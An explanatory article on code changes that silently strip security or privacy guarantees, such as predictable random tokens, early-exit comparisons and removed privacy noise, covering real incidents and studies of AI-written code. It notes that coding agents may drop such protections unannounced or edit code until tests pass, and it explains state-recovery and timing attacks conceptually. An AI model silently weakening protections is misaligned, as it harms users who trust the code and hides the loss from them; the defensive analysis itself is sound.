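# Code substitutions that silently remove security or privacy guarantees

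## What a security or privacy guarantee is, and why tests miss its loss

A program can return correct results and still lack a property that its author needed. The code in a password-reset link must be one that a stranger couldn't guess. A hospital that publishes patient counts may need to add random noise to them so that nobody can tell from the totals whether a particular person was a patient. Neither property is visible in the output, so other methods can produce output that looks the same without the protection. These methods often take less typing or run faster. If a programmer swaps one in without saying so, the software keeps working but the protection is lost.

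The problem is older than artificial intelligence, but language models now write a lot of software. These models are programs that learn from large bodies of text and can generate code. A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code in a project with little supervision. It chooses its methods line by line, and the person who set the task may check little more than whether the tests pass.

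### A clinic's web service

A hypothetical clinic runs a small web service in Python. When a patient forgets a password, the service emails a link containing a random token. When the patient follows the link, the service compares its token with the one on file. The service also publishes how many patients have certain diagnoses, adding a little noise to each count. The three relevant lines of code are below, each followed by a replacement.

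```python
# 1. Make the token for a reset link
token = secrets.token_hex(16)                     # before
token = f"{random.getrandbits(128):032x}"         # after

# 2. Check the token that comes back
ok = hmac.compare_digest(sent, stored)            # before
ok = sent == stored                               # after

# 3. Publish a patient count
published = round(count + laplace(1 / epsilon))   # before
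published = count                                 # after
```

Both versions of the first line produce 32 hexadecimal digits. The original gets them from a secure random generator, whose next output nobody can feasibly predict from earlier ones. The documentation of Python's *secrets* module lists password resets among its uses. The replacement uses an ordinary random generator, which is fast and has good statistical properties, but anyone who learns its internal state can predict its output. Python's documentation warns against using it for purposes like password resets and describes its module as "designed for modelling and simulation, not security or cryptography".

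In the second pair, even the return value is the same, since `compare_digest` in Python's *hmac* module is documented as returning `a == b`. The difference is in how long the comparison takes. Plain `==` can stop at the first character that does not match, so its running time can reveal information about the stored token. `compare_digest` avoids that shortcut.

The third line uses `laplace`, a stand-in for a library function, to add a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. `epsilon`, usually written ε, is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy. With ε at 0.5 and a true count of 412, the original might publish 414 on one run and 409 on the next, while the replacement publishes 412 both times. Someone who reads one number on the clinic's web page cannot tell which line produced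 it.

### Functional behaviour, guarantees and adversaries

A program's functional behaviour is what it returns for given inputs, and this is what ordinary tests check. The clinic's tests might check that a token has 32 hexadecimal digits and differs from the previous one, that the service accepts the right token and refuses a wrong one, and that a published count is within 20 of the true count. All three replacements pass these tests. The originals also pass, except in fewer than one run in 20,000, when the noise on a count exceeds 20.

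A guarantee is a property that must hold against an adversary or across many possible runs. An adversary is anyone who tries to defeat the guarantee, which means little until someone states what the adversary can see and do. An adversary attacking the clinic's tokens might request dozens of reset links for their own account, study the tokens, and try to compute the one that the service will send to somebody else. An adversary attacking the comparison would submit guesses and time the replies. The noise has to protect against an adversary who is harder to withstand, a reader of the published counts who may already know the record of every patient except one.

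Cryptographers also limit the adversary's computing power. In *A Direct Lazy Sampling Proof Technique in Probabilistic Relational Hoare Logic* (2023), the adversary is a "distinguisher", a randomised algorithm that has to tell two probability distributions apart in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Without such a limit, no practical generator would count as secure, because an adversary could try every possible internal state.

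A silent substitution replaces a method, without telling the user, with one that gives similar outputs but lacks its guarantee. Whether a line of code counts as one depends on what it is used for. `random.getrandbits(128)` is fine in a traffic simulation, where nobody gains by predicting its output. It is unsafe for generating the token in a reset link, because the token is only useful if attackers can't predict it.

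### Properties of many runs

The three guarantees rest on different mathematics, but none of them is a property of a single run.

Whether a token is predictable depends on what an attacker can compute from the other outputs. No feature of the token's 32 digits makes them predictable or unpredictable, and either version of the line could have printed them. *On Session Typing, Probabilistic Polynomial Time, and Cryptographic Experiments (Long Version)* (2022) defines a generator as pseudorandom when its output is indistinguishable from a truly random sequence of the same length. This definition concerns a generator and an observer, so it has no meaning for an individual string.

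Suppose that one token comparison took 80 nanoseconds. Nobody can tell from this whether the timing leaks the secret without knowing how long the same comparison takes when the secret is different. *Binsec/Rel* (2019), which presents a tool for checking compiled programs, explains that an ordinary safety property rules out something bad along one execution, whereas the constant-time property relates two executions.

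Differential privacy, the guarantee behind the clinic's noise, limits how much the probability of any output can change between two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in one person's data. With ε at 0.5, the limit is a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. The replacement line breaks any such limit. If the clinic has 412 patients with a diagnosis, the line publishes 412 with probability 1, but if one of those patients had stayed away, it would publish 412 with probability 0. The original line could also have published 412, so that output alone doesn't show which line ran. For this reason, Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic*, class the guarantee as a probabilistic property of two runs. They add that program verification, which aims to prove properties rather than test samples, also typically reasons about one execution at a time.

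The formal name for properties of this kind is hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) describes a system as the set T of all its traces, where a trace is the sequence of states the system passes through in one run. A trace property P is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if every one of its traces is permitted (T ⊆ P). One of the paper's examples is the rule that a system may not write to the network after it has read from a file. A tester can check each run against this rule separately, and a single violation shows that the system does not satisfy it.

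A hyperproperty H is a set of permitted *systems*, and a system satisfies it if its whole set of traces T is a member (T ∈ H). A simple example is an upper limit on the mean response time over all runs. Whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were, so nobody can classify runs as good or bad in advance. Researchers had studied particular hyperproperties long before the name existed. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, traces one of them, noninterference, to 1982. Noninterference requires that the actions of users with secret clearance make no difference to what other users observe. Finkbeiner also gives examples outside security, such as error-correcting codes, in which every two code words must differ in some minimum number of places, so no code word is right or wrong by itself.

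### Why the tests pass

Clarkson and Schneider give an example that has almost the same form as two of the clinic's swaps. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret, since 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is. A replacement system that always outputs the secret bit produces only outputs that the old system was permitted to produce, but it reveals the secret every time.

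The clinic's tests cannot catch the first and third replacements for the same reason. If a test examines one output and passes for everything the original line could print, it also passes for the replacement, no matter how many times it runs, because the replacement prints only what the original could have printed.

The comparison loses its guarantee in a different way. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a large class of hyperproperties survive any change that only removes some of a system's possible behaviours. These are the hyperproperties whose violation can always be shown by a finite set of partial runs, however those runs continue. Constant time is one of them, so the plain `==` must break it by adding behaviours, which here are new durations. None of these durations is wrong in itself. A test that records only whether the answer was true or false ignores them, and a test that requires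 an answer within a millisecond accepts them all.

Better tests could close part of the gap. A test that publishes the same count a hundred times and looks for variation would expose the third replacement, because 412 would come up every time. It would not expose noise at a tenth of the proper scale, because the published number would still change in about 8 of the 100 runs. Two runs are enough to demonstrate a constant-time violation if the tester happens to pick the right two secrets and can measure finely enough. Verification tools can compare pairs of runs systematically. *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (2016) describes one that builds a second program to simulate two executions of the first, so that a property of pairs of runs can be checked on single runs of the new program.

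Unpredictability is the hardest property to test from outside. A tester who tries and fails to predict the next token has learned only that one method of attack does not work, while the guarantee covers every feasible method. Statistical checks for repeats or uneven digit frequencies do not help much either, because ordinary random generators, which are not secure, are also designed to produce good statistics.

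Some tests even fail because the guarantee is in place. If the clinic's programmer tightened the accuracy check from 20 to 1, the original line would fail it in about 47 percent of runs at ε = 0.5, and the replacement would never fail. A check that the same data always give the same published number would have a similar effect. A person or coding agent who edits the code until such tests pass will end up removing the noise.

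### Bugs, disclosed compromises and backdoors

An ordinary bug changes functional behaviour. If the service issued tokens with 31 digits or refused a valid link, a test would fail or a patient would complain. A silent substitution causes neither, so the first sign of it may be an attack.

A disclosed compromise can contain the same code as a silent substitution. Suppose the library for Laplace noise is missing from the clinic's server, so the programmer uses exact counts for now and tells the clinic. The code protects patients no better than a silent substitution would, but the clinic can hold back the figures until somebody installs the library. Some cases are borderline, such as a comment deep in a file that the clinic's staff will never open. Disclosure is meant to let the user decide, and a comment that the user has no realistic chance of seeing does not serve that purpose.

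A backdoor is a weakness that someone plants on purpose in order to exploit it, or to let an accomplice do so. Its code can also be identical to that of a silent substitution, differing only in the intention behind it. Someone may write `random` where `secrets` belongs out of haste, ignorance or a habit from other projects, and a reader can't tell which from the finished line.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness that gives security specialists a common vocabulary for these faults. The MITRE Corporation maintains it with sponsorship from the US Department of Homeland Security. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as an exploitable instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product. The clinic's code has a weakness as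 soon as the new line goes in, even if no attacker ever finds the service. Version 5.0 of the catalogue, released on October 28, 2026, has 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

Two CWE entries closely match the clinic example. MITRE's *CWE-338* covers the use of a cryptographically weak random number generator in a security context, and its real cases include a PHP web framework that made its tokens with an ordinary generator. MITRE's *CWE-208* covers observable differences in timing, and its cases include a Java framework that checked message signatures by plain string comparison. Both entries date from 2006, long before language models wrote code. They describe the state of a program but not how it got that way, so a count of CWEs in code measures how often protections are missing. It does not show whether the user had asked for the protection or whether the author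 mentioned leaving it out.

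## Predictable random numbers in place of secure ones

The clinic's first replacement line made a reset token with Python's `random` module instead of `secrets`. Both modules use a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that computes a long sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who has the seed can compute the same sequence.

### The next-bit test

Cryptographers state the requirement for a secure generator as a guessing game. An adversary who knows the algorithm but not the seed sees the first *i* bits of output and has to guess the next one. Tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time. The generator passes the next-bit test if, whatever *i* is, every adversary that runs in polynomial time has

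Pr[correct guess] ≤ 1/2 + δ(n)

where n is the length of the seed in bits and δ(n) is negligible, meaning that as n grows it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such power.

Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator that passes the next-bit test also passes every other test that runs in polynomial time. The test therefore covers adversaries who try something other than guessing the next bit, and it is equivalent to the definition of pseudorandomness given earlier, that nobody can feasibly tell the output from a truly random sequence.

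Practical secure generators use ciphers and hash functions to make their output unpredictable. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under a secret key and outputs the results. An attacker would have to break the cipher to recover the key from the outputs. The operating system derives the key from events that outsiders can't observe, such as the exact timing of hardware signals. Python's `secrets` module gets its numbers from the operating system's generator.

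### From outputs to internal state

Ordinary random number generators use arithmetic that takes less computation than a cipher and is easier to reverse. A toy version stores a number between 0 and 15. At each step it multiplies that number by 5, adds 3, and takes the remainder after division by 16. It outputs the result and stores it for the next step. Starting from 1, it produces 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and 1, and then repeats. Each number appears once every sixteen steps, so the output passes a test that counts frequencies, but anyone who knows the rule and sees an 8 can predict that 11 comes next.

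The Mersenne Twister, the generator in Python's `random`, has a state of 624 words of 32 bits each, and its sequence repeats after 2^19937 − 1 steps. For each output, it takes the next word of the state and scrambles the bits. The scrambling improves the output's statistical properties but doesn't hide the state, because it is a fixed, public operation that anyone can reverse. An observer who reverses it for 624 consecutive outputs has a complete copy of the state and can predict every later output.

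Collecting 624 outputs from the clinic would not take long. Each call to `random.getrandbits(128)` uses four of them, so 156 consecutive tokens are enough. An attacker could request 156 reset links for their own account, work out the generator's state, request a link for another patient and compute the token that the service has just emailed to that patient. The attack is harder if other people make requests in between or if the server runs several processes, each with its own generator, but neither is guaranteed to prevent it.

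Statistical tests miss the problem because they check for a fixed list of patterns, such as too many zeros or a correlation between neighbouring numbers. The rule that connects the Mersenne Twister's first 624 words to its next 624 is usually not on the list. Some test suites do check for linear structure, and the Mersenne Twister fails that check given enough output, but a generator could pass it and still be predictable.

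V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js, uses a generator called xorshift128+ for `Math.random`. Its state has 128 bits, and each step only shifts bits and combines them with exclusive-or (addition without carrying). Each output bit is therefore a sum of bits from the starting state, and a handful of consecutive outputs gives enough equations to solve for all 128.

The browsers adopted this generator to fix a statistical fault. *Randstorm*, a disclosure by Unciphered, a company that recovers lost cryptocurrency wallets, describes a complaint by the programmer Mike Malone about V8's older generator in November 2015. Malone's company was making 22-character identifiers with `Math.random` and had expected a collision about once in six billion requests, but the odds of a collision reached 50 percent after only 30,000 identifiers. By 2016 the major browsers had switched to xorshift128+,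 which had better statistical properties but was not secure.

### Small seeds

Recovering a state takes a run of outputs, but if the seed is small, an attacker may need only one.

Suppose a service starts its generator from a 32-bit seed and then issues a 128-bit token. Each seed leads to exactly one first token, so at most 2^32 (4,294,967,296) of the 2^128 possible values can appear. An attacker who tests a million seeds a second gets through all of them in about 72 minutes, whereas trying every 128-bit value at the same rate would take about 10^25 years. Making the token longer does not help, because the number of seeds stays the same.

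To recognise the right seed, the attacker also needs a token generated from it. One is enough, because a given wrong seed has a negligible chance of reproducing all 128 bits. By default, Python avoids the problem by seeding `random` from the operating system's secure source, but programmers reintroduce it when they call `random.seed` with the time or a number like 42. A clock can provide much less than 32 bits of uncertainty. If the attacker knows which day the server started, a seed in whole seconds has only 86,400 possible values.

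One of the best-known failures in this field involved Debian, a widely used version of Linux. In May 2008 the Debian project announced that one of its own patches from 2006 had broken the random number generator in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to make encryption keys. A maintainer had removed code that triggered warnings from a memory-checking tool, but that code also fed unpredictable data into the generator. Without it, almost the only input that still varied was the number the system gives to each running process. Logins and encryption kept working, but the keys were no longer secure. Unciphered quotes the programmer Russ Cox, who wrote that affected systems could produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size for SSH, the standard method for logging in to remote computers. Even if all those keys were equally likely, a set of 214 would more likely than not include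 a duplicate.

In 2023, thieves stole cryptocurrency from wallets whose keys came from a 32-bit seed. Distrust's *Milk Sad Disclosure* traces the thefts to Libbitcoin Explorer, a wallet program. Its command `bx seed` produced the random value from which a new wallet derives its private keys, the numbers that allow someone to spend the money. The command used the Mersenne Twister, seeded with 32 bits of system time. NVD's *CVE-2023-39910 Detail*, the official US record of the flaw, lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.6.0 as affected and reports that the 32-bit limit applied regardless of settings. A user who asked for 256 bits therefore got a value of that length, but it was one of only about 4.3 billion possible values.

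The thefts took place in June and July 2023, according to *CVE-2023-39910* (2023), a record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The record also describes a dispute over disclosure, in which the vendor held that the documentation had advised against `bx seed` and others disagreed that this was sufficient. The command's name suggests the use that the documentation advised against.

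### Silent fallback

Developers who built wallets on early versions of BitcoinJS, a library for creating Bitcoin wallets in a web browser, could get a weak random number generator without choosing one. BitcoinJS called `SecureRandom()`, a function from an older library, JSBN. The function checked for a secure source called `window.crypto.random`, which Netscape Navigator 4 had provided in the 1990s but the browsers people used for Bitcoin did not. When the source was missing, `SecureRandom()` filled its pool of random data from `Math.random` without reporting an error.

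This is a silent fallback. The program tries the secure source, finds it missing, and goes on with an ordinary one. A present-day version might look like this:

```javascript
function randomWord() {
  if (globalThis.crypto?.getRandomValues) {
    return crypto.getRandomValues(new Uint32Array(1))[0];
  }
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * 2 ** 32);
}
```

The last line looks like good practice because it lets the function work everywhere. A reviewer who searches for the secure call will find it. Tests pass both on a current browser, which uses the secure branch, and in an environment without the secure call, which uses the other branch. To keep the guarantee, the programmer has to replace the last line with an error, so that a wallet program would refuse to make a key when the secure call is unavailable. Giving up availability for security in this way is sensible for a private key, but not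 for the colours in a chart.

People knew that browsers lacked a secure source of random numbers long before anyone measured the damage. Emily Stark, Michael Hamburg and Dan Boneh wrote in 2009, two years before the first BitcoinJS code, that no major browser implemented `window.crypto.random`. In April 2018, an anonymous message to a mailing list for Bitcoin developers warned about `SecureRandom()` and attributed the problem to a faulty comparison in the code, but named neither JSBN nor BitcoinJS. Mustafa Al-Bassam replied that the real cause was the missing function, and Unciphered gives the same cause. Unciphered found the problem again in January 2022 while helping a customer who was locked out of a wallet, and named it Randstorm. The Hacker News (2023) reported the disclosure in November of that year.

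A Bitcoin private key should contain 256 bits of unpredictability. For affected wallets made before March 2012, Unciphered typically needed about 2^48 trials to recover one. At a million trials a second, that would take one machine about nine years, or a thousand machines a little over three days. Later wallets are harder to attack because websites began to mix in the timing of keystrokes and mouse clicks, which added 6 to 12 bits each. However, someone who pasted in a password instead of typing it could still end up with a weak key.

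Unciphered's *When Cryptographic Weaknesses Strike More Than Twice* estimates that wallets with potentially weak keys hold about 1.4 million bitcoin. The figure measures exposure rather than theft, and some of the wallets are far harder to attack than others. A software update cannot repair an existing key, so the owners have to move their money to new wallets.

### Where an ordinary generator is enough

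Many programs don't need unpredictable random numbers. GitHub's *Insecure randomness*, the documentation for a security check in its code scanner CodeQL, gives the rule of thumb that a value is security-sensitive if predicting it would let an attacker do something they otherwise couldn't. Predicting how snowflakes drift in an animation wouldn't help an attacker, so an ordinary generator is fine. An ordinary generator is often better for a scientific simulation, because researchers can rerun the program with the same seed and get the same result. A load balancer that assigns each request to a random server normally needs only an even spread. The clinic's privacy noise does need a secure generator, since a reader who could predict the noise could subtract it.

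A value's purpose can also change after the code is written. Suppose the clinic's staff software numbers appointments with `random`. An outsider who predicts an appointment number gains nothing, because only staff can look appointments up. A year later, to spare patients a login, a programmer adds a page that shows an appointment to anyone who enters its number. The number now works as a password, although the line that generates it has not changed. To catch the problem, someone reviewing the new page would have to check how the numbers are generated.

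Randstorm shows that a predictable random value can weaken security even if it is never used as a credential. To attack a wallet, Unciphered usually needed another value from the same `Math.random` sequence as the private key, typically the wallet's identifier. The identifier helped reveal the generator's state, and the private key depended on earlier or later outputs of that generator.

For identifiers, a secure generator is the cautious choice even when nobody can yet name an attack. It usually adds very little overhead, and the Go language now uses one by default even for its ordinary random functions. But a secure generator does not guarantee a strong password. GitHub's own example of a good password function joins a fixed word to a single 32-bit number from a secure generator. The number is unpredictable, but it has only 4.3 billion possible values, as in the seed example. An attacker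 with a stolen file of quickly computed password hashes (scrambled forms that let a service check a password without storing it) could try them all.

### Counts from AI-written code

The most direct evidence that AI assistants often use weak randomness comes from their early years. Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, searched GitHub for files and projects whose developers credited an AI assistant. They removed programming exercises by hand and kept 733 Python and JavaScript snippets, mostly from 2022 and 2023. GitHub's Copilot had produced 672 of them. The researchers ran two scanners on each snippet, checked the warnings manually, and found 628 weaknesses in 200 snippets. The most common type was CWE-330, the use of insufficiently random values, with 114 cases (18 percent). This broader category includes CWE-338.

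Each of the 114 cases is a single finding, and one file can contain many. Fu and colleagues also report that CWE-330 was common in game code, where a predictable dice roll is often harmless. The manual check was meant to remove false alarms, but at least some of these cases would probably not count as security-sensitive under GitHub's rule of thumb, though online poker for money would.

The same researchers then asked Copilot Chat, a conversational version of the assistant, to repair 55 cases of CWE-330. The built-in `/fix` command removed 5. A prompt asking it to check for a security weakness and fix any it found removed 13. When the prompt included the scanner's warning, Copilot Chat removed 54. A weakness counted as removed if the scanners no longer reported it. Even so, the increase from 5 to 54 suggests that the assistant could write the secure version but seldom did until it was told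 what the problem was.

*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) reports different results for a larger GitHub collection of 7,703 files, gathered in February 2024 and mostly credited to ChatGPT. Schreiber and Tippe scanned the files with CodeQL alone, and neither CWE-330 nor CWE-338 was among the five most common weaknesses for any combination of assistant and language. The choice of scanner probably explains part of the difference. Bandit, which Fu and colleagues used alongside CodeQL for Python, warns about most calls to `random` whatever their purpose, while CodeQL's JavaScript check looks for a path from a weak generator to a sensitive value.

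Neither study included human-written code for the same tasks. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took 285,249 Python functions from public projects and had three models write their own versions from the original descriptions. The scanner Semgrep reported these numbers of CWE-330 findings:

| Author of the code | CWE-330 findings | Per 1,000 functions |
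|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 1,272 | 4.5 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2,045 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1,853 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1,889 | 6.6 |

The models' rates are about 45 to 60 percent higher than the human rate. ChatGPT's functions were also just over half as long as the human ones, so its rate per line of code was about three times as high. But Semgrep matches patterns in a program's text, which do not always show whether a random value protects anything. An extended version of the comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), repeats the Python counts and explains that Semgrep's lower severity levels mark findings whose risk depends on context. It also adds C, and CWE-330 is not among the ten leading weaknesses in C or Java. All three models in the Python comparison are now old.

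Manual review can greatly reduce such counts. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined real conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, including 3,032 in which the model wrote code that used random numbers. After reading the suspicious cases in context, the researchers confirmed only 17 weak generators in security-sensitive places, 15 in Java and 2 in Python. That is fewer than 1 in 170 conversations, but it is not a failure rate for security code, because most of the 3,032 may not have needed a secure generator.

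*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on tasks where security did matter. The models received 100 prompts about key generation, random numbers and the choice of ciphers. An analysis tool from the authors' own company flagged a weakness in 25 percent of the resulting programs on average, the lowest rate among the study's five categories. That figure combines weak randomness with broken or outdated ciphers, so the share of programs that used an ordinary generator where a secure one was needed could be anywhere from zero to 25 percent.

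## Ordinary comparison in place of constant-time comparison

The clinic's second replacement line checked a reset token with Python's `==` instead of `hmac.compare_digest`. Because `==` can stop at the first mismatch, how long it takes can leak information about the token. Security researchers call this kind of leak a timing side channel.

### Guessing a code one byte at a time

Paragon Initiative Enterprises, a software security company, illustrates the early exit by comparing "apple" with "acorn" and then with "pecan". The comparison with "acorn" takes a few nanoseconds longer because the first letters match, so the computer also has to compare the second letters.

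Suppose a laboratory sends test results to a clinic over the internet. It attaches a message authentication code to each one, a 16-byte value computed from the message and a secret key it shares with the clinic. The clinic's server recomputes the code and accepts the message only if the two codes match. An attacker without the key who wants to submit a forged result has to find the right code for it among 2^128 possibilities (about 3.4 × 10^38), which is far too many for blind guessing to work.

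An early exit lets the attacker guess the 16-byte code one byte at a time. The attacker sends the forged message 256 times, with a different first byte in the code each time. The comparison stops at the first byte in all but one case, where it goes on to the second byte and the reply takes slightly longer. The attacker keeps that first byte, tries all 256 values of the second, and continues in the same way until the last byte, which is correct when the server accepts the message. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates. The clinic's reset tokens have 32 hexadecimal digits with 16 possible values each, so 512 candidates are enough.

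The attack depends on the comparison going byte by byte. Many library routines compare 8 or more bytes in one step, and an attacker who must guess 8 bytes at once has 2^64 candidates for the first step alone. But a programmer who writes `==` seldom knows which routine will run on the server, and an upgrade can change it.

### How many timings an attack needs

A single reply time is of little use, because random delays in the network and the server (jitter) are usually much larger than the difference that the attacker is looking for. The attacker therefore times each candidate repeatedly and takes the average. If individual timings vary with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n timings varies with a standard deviation of only σ/√n. To detect a difference of d, the attacker needs

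σ/√n ≈ d, and so n ≈ (σ/d)²

With 10 microseconds of jitter and a difference of 1 nanosecond, σ/d is 10,000 and the attacker needs about 10^8 timings of each candidate. With 50 nanoseconds of jitter, σ/d is 50 and about 2,500 timings are enough. The table applies these figures to all 4,096 candidates, assuming the attacker can send 1,000 requests a second.

| Jitter | Difference per byte | Timings per candidate | Total requests | Duration |
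|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 1 nanosecond | 100,000,000 | 410 billion | 13 years |
| 10 microseconds | 100 nanoseconds | 10,000 | 41 million | 11 hours |
| 50 nanoseconds | 1 nanosecond | 2,500 | 10 million | 2.8 hours |

The middle row might apply to a comparison loop in a slow scripting language. All the figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. An attacker who wants each correct byte to stand out by four standard errors needs 32 times as many timings, which turns 2.8 hours into almost four days and 13 years into more than 400. The attacker can offset some of this increase by keeping only the fastest replies, which contain the least noise because congestion can delay a reply but can't speed it up.

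### Comparing without an early exit

A constant-time comparison looks at every byte and gives its answer only at the end. In Python, the idea looks like this:

```python
def same(a, b):
    if len(a) != len(b):
        return False
    difference = 0
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        difference |= x ^ y
    return difference == 0
```

The operator `^` is exclusive-or, which gives zero for two equal bytes and a nonzero value for unequal ones. The operator `|=` copies any 1 bits from that result into `difference`, and later steps never clear them. If the codes are 7f 03 c9 and 7f 13 c8 in hexadecimal, the three exclusive-ors are 00, 10 and 01, and `difference` ends up as 11. A wrong guess takes the same number of steps whether its first byte or its last byte is wrong.

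The function returns early when the lengths differ. Paragon Initiative Enterprises considers this harmless for authentication codes because their length is public. The company recommends using the language's built-in function where one exists, such as `hash_equals` in PHP.

For languages without such a function, the company describes an alternative called Double HMAC, which uses HMAC, a standard keyed hash. The program picks a new random key for each comparison, computes the HMAC of both values under that key, and compares the results with an ordinary `==`. The comparison may still stop early, but where it stops depends on the random key, so an attacker who repeats a guess and averages the times learns nothing about the original bytes.

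### Timing attacks over real networks

Programmers often object that the internet is too noisy for timing attacks to work. TechTarget describes the conventional view that an attacker on the other side of the European Union would need thousands of repeated transmissions and that an attack from another continent would be practically impossible.

Published measurements support the objection when the comparison is fast and the attacker is distant. Brumley and Boneh, in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003), extracted private keys over a local network from a web server that used OpenSSL, but that leak came from the arithmetic of decryption, where timing differences are much larger than in a string comparison. Crosby, Riedi and Wallach, in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* (2009), designed filters to reduce the effect of jitter, which let an attacker measure events to within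 15 to 100 microseconds across the internet and to within 100 nanoseconds on a local network. A 1-nanosecond difference is 15,000 times smaller than the best internet figure.

In *Timeless Timing Attacks*, Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues (2020) showed how a timing attack can avoid the effects of network jitter. The attacker puts two requests into a single network packet, so that the server receives them together and processes them at the same time. The attacker then records which reply comes back first, rather than how long each takes. Any delay on the way to the server affects both requests equally and cancels out. If neither request takes longer to process, each reply should come first about half the time, so a lasting imbalance over many pairs reveals a difference. The method works against web servers that use HTTP/2, a version of the web's protocol that allows several requests over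 one connection. It also works against Tor onion services, which hide a server's location, and against a Wi-Fi login method.

In *Timeless Timing Attacks*, a talk about the same research, Vanhoef put the smallest detectable difference at 100 nanoseconds over any internet connection. This is at least 150 times finer than the earlier internet measurements and equals what Crosby and colleagues achieved on a local network, but it is still 100 times coarser than the 1 nanosecond that a fast comparison might leak per byte. The experiments therefore show that distance no longer protects slower comparisons, such as the one in the table's middle row, but not that an attacker can recover an authentication code over the internet by timing a fast `==`.

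Trail of Bits' *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support*, a proposal by a security company to compiler developers, includes in its threat model attackers who can run code on the same computer as the victim and take precise measurements there. Anyone who rents space on a shared server might be able to do this. The last row of the table applies to such attackers.

In some programs an early exit is harmless, however close the attacker is to the server. Suppose the clinic stores only a hash of each reset token, hashes the token it receives, and compares the two hashes with `==`. An attacker could learn the first few bytes of the stored hash by timing the replies. Each further byte takes about 256 times as much computation, because the attacker has to find tokens whose hashes start with all the bytes known so far. Even the complete hash would not help, since nobody can recover a random 128-bit token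 from it. Passwords are more exposed because people choose them from a much smaller range. If the service uses a fast hash that anyone can compute, an attacker who learns a few bytes can rule out almost every entry in a list of common passwords without contacting the server again.

A strict limit on attempts also helps. If the clinic cancels a reset link after five wrong tokens, an attacker can't collect 2,500 timings. The limit has to apply to the token itself, because attackers can spread their requests over many IP addresses. A server that checks authentication codes on incoming messages often has no such limit. Since `compare_digest` is no harder to write than `==` and its extra running time is negligible, the usual advice is to use it for every secret without first analyzing whether a timing attack is feasible.

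### An agent's password check in Django

Skipping a whole computation can cause a much larger timing leak than skipping a few bytes of a comparison. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this in code that an AI agent wrote for Django, a Python web framework. The paper's benchmark, SusVibes, gives coding agents feature requests from real projects in which human programmers had once introduced a vulnerability.

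SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, had to write `verify_password()`, an internal function that checks a password against the stored hash. Websites hash passwords with deliberately slow functions so that a thief who steals the hashes can test relatively few guesses a second. A single check might take a tenth of a second.

This slowness creates a problem for the login page. When someone enters a username that doesn't exist, there is no stored hash to check, and an instant refusal would reveal that nobody has that name. Django avoids this by doing a hash computation anyway. The same care is necessary for accounts that exist but have no usable password, perhaps because their owners log in through an employer's system. In simplified form, the secure function and the agent's function treat these accounts as follows:

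```python
# Secure version
if password is None or not is_usable(stored):
    run_dummy_hash()
    return False

# Agent's version
if password is None or not is_usable(stored):
    return False
```

Both versions refuse the login, so the agent's code was functionally correct. But the site now answered faster for these accounts than for usernames that didn't exist. An attacker could submit a list of names with any password and identify these accounts by their quicker refusals. Zhao and colleagues mention targeted spam, phishing and credential stuffing (trying passwords stolen from one site on another) as possible consequences.

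Internet noise does not protect against this leak. If the dummy hash takes 100 milliseconds and the jitter is 10 milliseconds, (σ/d)² is 0.01, so a single request per username could be enough. The leak does not expose accounts with ordinary passwords. The agent's version still computes the full hash for them, so they look the same as usernames that do not exist.

The agent's instructions included a general reminder to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The feature request described only what the function should do, because the benchmark's designers deliberately left security out. Someone who doesn't know why the dummy hash is there could easily mistake it for wasted work, and a project's ordinary tests give no reason to add it. Django's human developers made the same mistake and later fixed it. Zhao and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, so it doesn't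 show how often agents get this function wrong.

### A warning from Claude Code

AI assistants also catch timing leaks that people overlook. In *Constant-Time Equality Check In ColdFusion*, the web developer Ben Nadel describes using an ordinary comparison in a simple login check written in ColdFusion, a language for web applications. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, objected without being asked that the comparison could allow a timing attack. Nadel thought an attack would probably work only in theory, but replaced the comparison anyway.

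The replacement was a hand-written function that combined the bytes with exclusive-or, like the Python example above. A reader soon found a bug in it. The function checked that the two strings had the same number of characters and then looped over their bytes, but an accented letter takes two bytes in the usual encoding, so comparing "féobar" (seven bytes) with "feobar" (six bytes) would cause an error. Nadel had considered Java's `MessageDigest.isEqual` but had found no documentation that it ran in constant time. The same reader then found a note in one Java version's documentation saying that it did.

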